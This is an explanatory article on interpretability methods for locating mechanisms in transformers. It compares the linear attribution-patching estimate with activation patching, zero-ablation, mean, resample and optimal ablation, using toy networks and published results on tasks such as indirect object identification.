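# Zero-ablation, integrated gradients and causal scrubbing: locating mechanisms in neural networks when linear patching fails

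## What are these methods for, and what does linear patching assume?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. A language model contains millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody set by hand, so a researcher who wants to know how the model recalls a fact must first find which of its parts are responsible. Researchers call this search localisation, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) describes it as a key step in the field.

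The most direct way to localise a behaviour is to change one part of the network, rerun it and observe the output. Large models have too many parts to test this way, so researchers often estimate each part's effect from a gradient (the slope of the output with respect to that part), then rank the estimates or add them up. This is fast, and it is accurate whenever the network responds linearly. Zero-ablation, integrated gradients and causal scrubbing avoid this approximation or rely on it less. Zero-ablation is an intervention that sets a part's output to zero and reruns the network. Integrated gradients is a calculation that averages many gradients instead of using one. Causal scrubbing is a test of an existing hypothesis about how the network works.

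### The parts of a transformer, and a task to test on

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call each token's vector, as it is updated through the layers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each token separately and consist of neurons, units that each pass one number through a non-linear function. After the last layer, the model turns the stream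 into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

A component is any internal part that a researcher can score, such as a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer, a learned feature, or a connection between two parts. Its activation is the value it outputs on a given input, which may be one number or a vector. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options, from whole layers to single neurons, and includes directions in activation space that researchers can find only with a separately trained tool.

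Many papers in this literature test their methods on one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. They traced most of the behaviour to 26 heads. These heads are an example of a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a behaviour.

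The logit difference is a metric, a single number computed from the output whose change the researcher wants to explain. It has two advantages over the probability of "Mary". It cancels the contributions of components that raise the logits of all names equally, and it is close to a linear function of the final residual stream. Probability is exponential in the logits, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that it exaggerates changes near a threshold and hides changes elsewhere.

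Patching also needs a matched pair of inputs. The clean input produces the behaviour, and the corrupted input is altered so that it does not. For IOI, a researcher can change the second "John" to "Mary", which flips the right answer, or use three unrelated names, which leaves no right answer. A component that behaves identically on both inputs scores zero, however much the model relies on it, so the choice of pair determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that handle the landmark and recall its city, while pairing it with an Italian version picks out those that register the language.

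### Activation patching and its linear estimate

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and stores the activations, then runs it on the clean input. When that second run reaches the chosen component, the researcher overwrites its activation with the stored one and lets all later layers recompute from there. The change in the metric is the component's effect. If M(a) stands for the metric as a function of that one activation, with everything else about the run held fixed, then

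effect = M(a_clean) − M(a_corrupted).

A positive effect means the component supported the behaviour, though some papers subtract the other way round. Researchers call this direction of patching noising, because it puts a corrupted value into a clean run. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that noising shows which activations the model needs to keep the behaviour, while denoising shows which ones are enough to restore it. The two methods can give completely different results for the same component.

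Measuring each effect takes one run of the model for every pair of inputs. This is manageable for a few hundred heads, but the number of runs becomes an obstacle for neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations, one per neuron per token, when the language model Chinchilla 70B reads a 1,024-token prompt.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a way around this. Instead of measuring M at both values of the activation, take its gradient at one of them and extrapolate:

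estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a.

The gradient comes from the clean run for noising and from the corrupted run for denoising. If the activation is a vector, the estimate is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, computes the gradient with respect to every activation in a single backward pass, so one forward pass on each input and one backward pass give an estimate for all components. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold when scoring each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger GPT-2 model.

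In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the estimate to the connections between components and found that it recovered circuits better than the slower automated methods of the time. Nanda, though, recommended it only for generating hypotheses, to be followed by activation patching or causal scrubbing. Kramár and colleagues include that follow-up in their procedure by ranking all components by the estimate and then patching them, starting from the top. This catches components whose estimates are too high, but does much less for those whose estimates are wrongly close to zero, because patching usually stops before it reaches the bottom of the ranking.

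### Two assumptions, two toy networks

Attribution patching assumes that the metric follows a straight line between the two values of an activation. Adding up scores, or removing a set of components because each scored low, also assumes that the effects of several components add. Both assumptions are called linearity, so a check of one is easily mistaken for a check of the other. Linear additive patching relies on both, since it treats attribution patching scores, or single-component effects, as exact and additive.

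Two networks small enough to work out by hand illustrate the assumptions separately. In both, every activation is 1 on the clean input and 0 at the baseline, the reference value for measuring a component's contribution.

Toy A has one component, and its metric is g(a) = min(1, 2a), which rises with slope 2 until a reaches one half and then stays at 1. Taking a from its clean value of 1 to the baseline of 0 lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the curve is flat at the clean point, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching gives an estimate of 0 for the network's only component. The gradient at the baseline is no better, since a slope of 2 over a distance of 1 gives an estimate of 2. With only one component, no effects are summed, so the error comes entirely from the straight-line assumption. Kramár and colleagues describe the same problem in real attention heads,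 which can be on a flat part of their activation function on the clean input and off it on the corrupted one.

Toy B has two components and the metric f(a, b) = min(1, a + b). It is a continuous version of an OR gate, since either component alone can bring the metric to its maximum of 1. At the clean point, where a and b are both 1, removing either one leaves the metric at 1, an effect of 0. Removing both drops the metric to 0, an effect of 1. The gradients at the clean point are both 0, which matches the two single effects exactly. At the baseline, where a and b are both 0, the gradients are both 1, which is also exact because switching on either component alone raises the metric from 0 to 1. Each estimate is correct for its own component, but the estimates add up to 0 at the clean point and 2 at the baseline, when the joint effect is 1.

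| Change | Gradient taken at | Linear estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy A: a | clean point | 0 | 1 |
| Toy A: a | baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Toy B: a alone, b stays at 1 | clean point | 0 | 0 |
| Toy B: a alone, b stays at 0 | baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Toy B: a and b together | clean point | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Toy B: a and b together | baseline | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |

Additivity can also hold when the gradient estimates are wrong. Suppose a model consists of two copies of toy A side by side, and the metric is the sum of their outputs. Each copy has a true effect of 1 and the joint effect is 2, so additivity holds, but both gradients at the clean point are still 0.

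For smooth functions, calculus draws the same line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the metric around the starting activation. With δ for the change in activation,

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate (here for the change itself, without the sign convention above). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The remaining terms are the error for a single component. Moving two components together adds the term δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂, which depends on how the gradient for one component changes as the other moves. A test that moves only one component at a time cannot measure this term, however precise the test is. Zhang and Wang leave such cross terms out of their correction because, they argue, the terms matter for measurements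 on whole circuits but not for ranking single components. The toys have corners where the formula does not strictly apply. In toy A, the second derivative at the clean point is 0, so even a curvature correction there would miss the bend halfway along the path.

The interaction is the part of a joint effect that remains after subtracting the sum of the separate effects. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the effect of patching any set of components equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Toy B has only one such subset, and its interaction is +1 when measured from the clean side and −1 when measured from the baseline side.

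Better measurements of single components therefore do not help with the second assumption. Activation patching measures every individual effect correctly, but in toy B it still returns 0 and 0. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) correct attribution patching scores by measuring a small sample of components exactly. They note that low error on the separate effects does not imply that a circuit is faithful. Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, meaning that each component's activation is replaced with a value meant to carry no information. Measuring faithfulness therefore involves changing many components at once.

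Additivity can fail even without curvature. Suppose one head affects the output only through a second head in a later layer, and everything in between is linear. Patching either head, or both, produces the full effect, so the two individual scores sum to twice that effect. Nanda points out that attribution scores add across the heads of one layer, but that the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 cannot be summed in this way.

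The residual stream in a transformer is the sum of what its components write to it, but the effects of changing those components need not add. Hewitt explains why in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Changing one layer's contribution changes the input to every later layer, and those layers respond non-linearly, so most of the other terms in the sum change as well. Hewitt concludes that additive methods have to be justified by their results, not by the architecture. Heimersheim and Nanda are more optimistic and report, from experience, that most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits. These positions are compatible because a rule of thumb can hold for most components and still fail for redundant ones, where single-component scores are least informative.

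It is harder to say how often real models resemble toy B. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still performed IOI well, except when they knocked out the first layer. When they knocked out all the later MLP layers together, it could no longer do the task. Redundancy among those layers could explain this, but so could eleven small losses adding up to a large one, and the result as they describe it doesn't show which explanation is right.

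### What the three methods return

Kramár and colleagues describe zero-ablation as a classic form of causal attribution. The researcher sets a component's activation to zero, reruns the rest of the network and records how far the metric falls. This measures the effect of removing the component directly instead of extrapolating it from a gradient, and gives a score per component, or per group if several are zeroed together. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, to score input features such as pixels and words, and interpretability researchers have since applied it to internal activations. It follows the activations along a path from a baseline to their actual values, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change. This also gives a score per component, and the scores sum to the difference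 between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Causal scrubbing, described by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, requires an explanation of which information each part of the model carries and how the parts combine it. Any such explanation implies that some activations could be replaced with activations from other inputs without changing the behaviour. The method makes those replacements throughout the network and measures how much of the behaviour survives, giving one score for the whole explanation and no ranking of components.

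## How wrong is the linear estimate for a single component?

For a single component, the error of attribution patching is everything after the first term in the expansion by Zhang and Wang, and it depends on how much the metric bends between the two activations. To see where that error comes from, move a fraction t of the way along the patch δ, so that t = 0 is the original activation a and t = 1 is the patched one. The metric along this route is

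φ(t) = M(a + tδ).

The true change is φ(1) − φ(0). Attribution patching estimates it as φ′(0) = ∇M · δ, the slope at the starting point times the whole distance. But the slope changes along the route, at the rate δᵀH(a + tδ)δ. A change in slope at t affects only the remaining 1 − t of the route, so the exact error is

error = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(a + tδ)δ dt.

If the curvature is constant, this integral equals half its value at the start. Otherwise there is a remainder, Φ:

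error = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ), with |Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ / 6.

Here H is the Hessian at the starting activation, and δᵀHδ is a single number that measures the curvature in the direction of the patch δ. ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch, and L₃ bounds how fast the curvature can change along the path. Doubling the patch doubles the linear estimate, but it multiplies the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight, so the estimate is less reliable for large patches.

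Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend on the same input X. If the query is 4X and the key is 5X, the product at X = 3 is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient at X = 3 is 120, so the linear estimate of the drop is 120 × 3 = 360. The estimate is 180 too high because it counts X twice, once through the query with the key held fixed and once through the key with the query held fixed. This excess equals the quadratic term, which is ½ × 40 × 3² = 180 because the second derivative is 40. Edin and colleagues correct for it by halving the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that share an input.

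### Saturation, cancellation and rescaling

An attention head uses a softmax to turn its scores into weights that sum to 1. When one position already has nearly all the weight, a small change in its score barely changes the weights. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key varies, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, which makes the error easy to calculate. Suppose patching a key moves the sigmoid's input from 5 to −5. The attention weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of −0.987. The slope at 5 is only 0.0066, so the linear estimate is −0.066, about 15 times too small. Adding the quadratic term brings the estimate to −0.39, which still misses more than half of the true change because the steep part of the curve is too far from the starting point.

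Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-12B on a prompt that asks for the country of a city. The linear estimate gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large true effects, and patching many of these changed the attention weights a lot. To correct this, they recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

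Kramár and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur with very little curvature. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true total. To prevent this, they use a procedure called GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the estimate each time and averages the absolute values. It takes one extra backward pass per layer.

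The evidence suggests that cancellation causes these misses, but it is incomplete. Among the neurons that GradDrop recovered most clearly in Pythia-12B, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. A third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain why it was missed. Cancellation also tends to depend on the pair of prompts, and GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many pairs.

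Edin and colleagues identify a further problem with the softmax, which they call attention self-repair. Take three positions with attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. Ablating the score of either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output doesn't change. The gradient has the same property. Writing uⱼ for the score at position j, sⱼ for its weight and gⱼ for the slope of the output z with respect to that weight,

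∂z/∂uⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

Every term vanishes when the positions with substantial weight contribute equally. The linear estimate is correct here, since ablating one score has no effect and activation patching would also return zero. As in toy B, neither method measures the joint effect of the two scores. A query, however, feeds into all the scores, so patching it can move weight away from both positions together, and the gradient can then badly underestimate the effect.

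Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it, causes both problems. Ablating one component usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies the other components and partly makes up for the loss. Gradients include this compensation. Including it is correct for estimating the effect of a single ablation, but Edin and colleagues argue that it understates the component's importance.

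The linear estimate fails when a patch replaces most of the stream. Suppose the clean and patched streams have the same length but point in perpendicular directions. After rescaling, the true change is the new direction minus the old one. The linear estimate contains only the new direction, because it uses the gradient at the clean stream, where shrinking the stream along its own direction doesn't change the rescaled result. Holding the scaling factor fixed gives the exact answer in this case. Kramár and colleagues repeat Nanda's advice to hold it fixed and expect this to help most with patches to the residual stream, but they did not test it.

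### Poor estimates, good rankings

In one of the first direct comparisons, Syed and colleagues (2023) used both attribution patching and activation patching to score the connections of a small model that completes Python docstrings, the descriptions programmers write for their functions. A straight-line fit to one set of scores explained only 27% of the variance in the other (R² = 0.27). This is puzzling because attribution patching recovered known circuits better than slower automated methods. It beat ACDC, which tests connections with activation patching, on two of three tasks, and ACDC won the third with a different metric.

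Syed and colleagues infer from the best-fit line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. This holds for the outliers they examined, where the metric levelled off on the way to the corrupted activation, but it is doubtful as a general description. The slope of a least-squares fit is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, and the correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52. The two sets of scores were therefore spread about equally widely, and the low slope reflects scatter rather than a uniform doubling.

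The estimates can fit poorly and still rank connections well. R² depends on the sizes of the scores, so a few badly estimated connections can lower it a great deal. Syed and colleagues measured circuit recovery by the area under a curve that depends only on whether connections inside the circuit rank above those outside it. An important connection whose estimate is three times too large still ranks near the top. On IOI, only six connections outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25, so the estimates could be quite inaccurate without mixing up the two groups.

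The two comparisons also used different standards. R² measured agreement with activation patching, while recovery measured agreement with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, which Syed and colleagues admit are imperfect. Beating ACDC at matching those circuits doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the connections that the linear estimate had kept improved the result further, so exact measurements still helped.

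The choice of metric can also make the estimate useless. The ACDC paper recommended KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original one. It is zero before any patching and cannot be negative, so its gradient at the clean point is zero for every component. The linear estimate therefore misses the whole effect, which is in the quadratic term and the remainder. Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as the logit difference for this reason.

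### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang found that correcting the linear estimate for an MLP neuron with the curvature of its own activation function makes the estimate worse, with errors above 750%. For a neuron with input z and activation function f, they compared this local curvature, f″(z), with the curvature of the metric through the whole network. Across three model families, the network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. They conclude that the error comes mainly from the response of the downstream network, not from the non-linearity at the patched component.

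The chain rule shows what a local correction leaves out. If G is the metric as a function of the neuron's output, then M(z) = G(f(z)) and

M″(z) = G″ · f′(z)² + G′ · f″(z).

The first term comes from G″, the curvature of the rest of the network. The second contains the local curvature, f″, multiplied by G′, the slope of everything downstream. The correction that Zhang and Wang tested uses f″ but omits both G″ and G′. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from scale, since G′ varies from neuron to neuron, and the comparison can't separate this effect from other causes.

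Their alternative computes the whole quadratic term. After the usual backward pass, a second one differentiates ∇M · δ to give the product Hδ without building the full Hessian. The calculation takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. The table gives their median relative errors against activation patching, as ranges over the models they tested.

| Component | Linear estimate | With quadratic term |
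|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1–7.4% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3–6.2% | 4.0–6.1% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 32.8–35.4% | 11.7–15.6% |
| Whole MLP layer (one model) | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Residual stream | 42.1–45.4% | 13.6–14.2% |

The two rows for neurons complicate the conclusion about downstream curvature. In Pythia-410M, the median error is 35.2% for patching a neuron before its activation function and 4.3% for patching it after. The two patches differ only in whether they pass through that function, so the neuron's own non-linearity seems to matter a great deal, even though its curvature at one point is a poor guide to the error. A correction still needs derivatives taken through the whole network.

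Even adding the full quadratic term can increase the error when the patch is large. For Pythia-410M on IOI, it raised the error on the five most important heads from 22.34% to 47.48%. Dividing the patch into five steps and correcting at each one reduced the error to 18.03%, close to the result from integrated gradients.

### Flagging estimates that may be wrong

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score that compares it with the estimate itself:

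R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|).

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. A score near 0 means the leading error is small, and a score near 1 means it may be as large as the estimate. Computing the score doesn't require activation patching, because it doesn't use the true effect. In the sigmoid example above, the score is about 4.9 and the actual error is almost 14 times the estimate, so the score understates the error but still shows clearly that the estimate is unreliable.

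Zhang and Wang tested how well the score identifies estimates with a relative error above 50%, using 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. The flagged group included 89% of the bad estimates (recall), and 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision). These figures imply that, for every 100 components, about 14 of the 40 flags are correct and about 2 of the 60 unflagged components have bad estimates. The score is therefore much more reliable when it doesn't flag a component than when it does, so a flag is a reason to measure the component rather than discard it.

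The best threshold depends on the setting. On GPT-2 with IOI, correcting only the components that scored above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the compute. In a separate test on three models, between 7% and 19% of components exceeded a threshold of 0.3, and correcting those lowered the median error by only 10% to 30%.

Attribution patching badly underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11). Over 50 IOI prompts, activation patching gave the head an effect of 0.765, the 7th largest of the model's 144 heads, while attribution patching gave it 0.174, which ranked 27th. A researcher who kept the top 26 heads by attribution patching, the size of the published IOI circuit, would have missed it by one place. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and adding the quadratic term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank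 to 12th. Such a miss was unusual, as the top 26 heads by attribution patching included the other 25 of the true top 26.

### When the linear estimate is good enough

The linear estimate works best for small components that do not feed straight into a strong non-linearity, such as attention head outputs and neurons after their activation function, where median errors are below 8%. It can be even more accurate for learned features. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small, using directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into many rarely active parts. The correlation between estimated and true effects was at least 0.9996. The estimate works poorly for whole layers and the residual stream, but there are few of these, and Kramár and colleagues suggest using ordinary activation patching for them unless long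 prompts make it require too much computation.

A low median can hide large errors in the most important components, so Zhang and Wang also report the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The smallest error was 7.41%, for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, a task that asks for a later year after text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Adding the quadratic term reduced it to 0.62%. This result needs caution. Zhang and Wang note that Gemma splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens, which the task was not designed for, and they left out the other methods for that reason. The error was 16.53% for the same model on IOI and 68.65% for Pythia-410M on factual completion.

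The linear estimate can rank components well even when it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. For Gemma-2-2B on factual completion, the estimate had an error of 51.71% on the top five heads. Yet its full ranking of heads agreed with activation patching better than in any other setting Zhang and Wang tested, with a Kendall correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement). With errors this large, the estimate can still help a researcher choose which heads to check, but it is not accurate enough for reporting effect sizes.

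Averaging over more prompts does not reliably fix the problem either. Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's error tended to have the same sign and a similar size from one prompt to the next. Averaging does not remove such consistent errors, but they can be corrected. On factual completion, measuring the error on a few prompts and adding the average to later estimates cut the error in each component's mean effect by 75% to 79%. On a single prompt, where the correction has to come from other components, it improved on using the same computation to measure the components with the largest estimates by at most 26%.

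An important component could still have an estimate near zero. Kramár and colleagues propose a check that patches random subsets of components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that leave it out. With enough samples, this gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component missing from the shortlist. The comparison is unbiased only if components don't interact. In the simple model they analyse, where components interact in pairs, the bias equals the component's total interaction with the others, multiplied by the probability of including each component in a subset.

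## What does zero-ablation measure, and why zero?

Zero-ablation measures a component's effect in four steps:

1. Run the model on an input and record the metric.
2. Run the model on the same input again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with 0, or with a vector of zeros.
3. Let all later layers recompute from there, and record the metric again.
4. Subtract the second reading from the first, and average the difference over many inputs.

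In the notation of activation patching,

zero-ablation score = M(a) − M(0),

where a is the activation in the intact run. A negative score means the component was holding the metric back. The method needs no corrupted input, so it works on any text.

The score is exact, but it measures only how far the metric falls when this component outputs zero and the rest of the network, left intact, recomputes its activations. The score therefore includes the effect of self-repair, in which later components sometimes change their output and partly make up for the loss. Because the score is exact, toy A gets its true effect of 1. In toy B, a researcher sees the joint effect only by zeroing both components in the same run.

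Like activation patching, zero-ablation takes one forward pass per component for each input, so scoring the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small takes 156 ablated runs and one shared intact run per input. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five main models with between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each. They chose components with gradient methods and tested the chosen set with zero-ablation, which takes one run per input regardless of the set's size.

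Zeroing a large set needs a comparison, since a network that loses a tenth of its parts will get worse at most things. Li and Subramani compare each set with a random one of the same size and the same mix of component types, drawn from outside it. Their measure of necessity is the extra accuracy lost:

necessity = (accuracy with the random set zeroed − accuracy with the chosen set zeroed) / intact accuracy.

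### Where zero means "off"

For some components, zero already represents the absence of a signal. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that input is positive and 0 otherwise, so zeroing the unit gives it the same output it normally has whenever its input is negative.

The features of many sparse autoencoders work the same way. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on features from Gemma-2-2B, using autoencoders in which each feature outputs exactly 0 unless its input passes a learned threshold. Each layer had 16,384 features, of which roughly 100 were active on an average token, so more than 99% were already at zero. The researchers wrote the residual stream as the autoencoder's reconstruction plus its error and kept the error fixed, so the model behaved as before until they zeroed a feature. Zero can still be an odd value on a particular input, for instance if two features always fire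 together and the researcher removes only one.

The case for zero is less clear for neurons in GPT-2 and most newer models, which use smooth variants of the ReLU. Their output approaches 0 for strongly negative inputs but is rarely exactly 0, and a neuron's average output may be far from 0.

An attention head has no off state, and its output may never be zero. The output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens the head attends to, transformed by a matrix, and the weights always sum to 1. A head with nothing useful to move still writes something to the residual stream, and training adjusted the later layers with that output present.

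The zero point can be arbitrary, since rewriting a network can change a component's zero-ablation score without changing what the network computes. Suppose we rewrite toy A using b = a − 0.5. The metric becomes min(1, 2b + 1), and every input gives the same output as before. On the clean input, b is 0.5 and the metric is 1. Setting b to 0 corresponds to setting a to 0.5, which leaves the metric at 1, so the component's score is now 0 instead of 1.

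GPT-2 contains an example of this. Each attention head averages vectors that include a fixed bias, and because the weights sum to 1, the bias adds a constant to the head's output. Moving that constant into the attention layer's bias leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Zeroing the head removes the constant in the original model but not in the modified one, so the same head can get two different scores. Replacing the head's output with its average would give the same result in both.

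### What normalisation does to the remaining signal

Zeroing a component also changes how much layer normalisation rescales the rest of the residual stream. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides each entry by the root mean square of the whole vector:

output_i = γ_i x_i / √(ε + mean(x²)).

Here γ_i is a learned scale and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a component contributes a vector of length 4 to the stream, at right angles to the rest, which has length 3, so the whole stream has length 5. Zeroing the component shortens the stream to 3, so the rest is 5/3 times as long after normalisation as it was before the ablation.

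This rescaling can give a nonzero score to a component that has no direct effect on the answer. If the component in the example affects all names equally, it adds nothing directly to the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". But if removing it makes the final normalisation enlarge the other contributions by 5/3, a logit difference of 3 becomes 5, and the component gets a score of −2. If a component instead partly cancels the rest of the stream, removing it lengthens the stream, and the normalisation shrinks every other contribution. When most of a component's output is the same on every input, replacing the output with its average keeps the length of the stream nearly constant, so it largely avoids both effects.

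Gemma 3 also normalises the sum of a layer's attention head outputs, so zeroing one head before this step changes the scale of the layer's other heads. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) computes the scale from the complete sum and applies it to each head separately, so that the heads' contributions add up exactly and removing one doesn't rescale the others. Ablating the same head in the same model can therefore give different scores, depending on whether the head is zeroed before or after the normalisation.

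### Mean, resample and optimal ablation

The usual alternatives keep the procedure and change the value. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another input drawn at random, so the result has to be averaged over several draws. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replaces it with the constant that does the least harm:

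a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's output and the intact model's output.

No formula gives a* directly. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Li and Janson classify all of these, along with zero-ablation, as total ablations because the replacement doesn't depend on the current input. Patching in an activation from a matched corrupted input is a partial ablation, because the matched input shares most of its words with the original and its activations still carry information about them. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation, but many papers call it resample ablation too, so readers can't tell from the name alone how much information a method removes.

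Toy A shows how far the results can differ. Let its activation be 0 on half of all inputs and 1 on the other half, with the metric g(a) = min(1, 2a) as before. The table gives the fall in the metric for each kind of input and the average squared difference between the ablated and intact outputs, which the optimal value minimises.

| Ablation | Replacement | Fall when a = 1 | Fall when a = 0 | Average squared difference |
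|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Resample | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 on average | −0.5 on average | 0.5 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

On the inputs where the component is active, its measured importance is exactly 1, 0 or 0.5, depending on the replacement. Mean ablation misses the effect because g has already reached its maximum at the mean, 0.5, so the ablated network behaves as if the component were always on. The component also never takes this mean value. The same can happen in a real model when a component's activations fall into two separate groups and the average lands between them.

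The column for inactive inputs shows why averaging signed changes can mislead. Over all inputs, resample ablation raises the metric as often as it lowers it, so the average fall is 0. A researcher relying on that average would conclude that the network's only component does nothing. Li and Janson avoid this cancellation by measuring the distance from the intact model's output.

### The out-of-distribution objection

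The main objection to zero-ablation is that it may damage the model in ways unrelated to the component's function. Later layers receive inputs unlike any in training, and their output may become erratic. Senthil Kumar gives this as the reason for avoiding zeros, since a drop in performance could mean that a connection mattered or only that the next layer received an unusual input.

Li and Janson make the objection precise by splitting the effect of an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one, or contradict information from other components and create a state that no training input produced. A measure of importance should capture deletion and as little spoofing as possible.

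Li and Janson argue for replacing a component's output with the optimal constant, the one that gives the lowest loss. Any total ablation removes all the information the component carried about the input, so two total ablations can differ only in the harm done by the replacement. The optimal constant does the least harm of any constant. A random replacement cannot achieve a lower loss, because its loss is an average over constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest value. Li and Janson conclude that any loss above this minimum comes entirely from spoofing.

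To measure this excess, they ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI, using six methods. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each prompt with random other names. The table shows the optimal loss as a share of each method's loss for the median component. It also shows how well each method's ranking of components agreed with that of counterfactual ablation.

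| Ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zeroing did nine times as much harm as replacing it with the best constant. By Li and Janson's reasoning, almost 90% of a typical zero-ablation score on this task is due to spoofing. Zero-ablation also distorts the ranking of components, which matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation much less closely than any other method's ranking does.

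In the loss column, only the size of the difference is a finding, because optimal ablation has the lowest loss of all total ablations by construction. The correlation column measures agreement with counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods where suitable prompts exist. But counterfactual ablation preserves all the information that the original and altered prompts share, including any that indicates the sentence needs a name. A component that supplies this shared information scores low under counterfactual ablation and may score high under zero-ablation, without either score being wrong.

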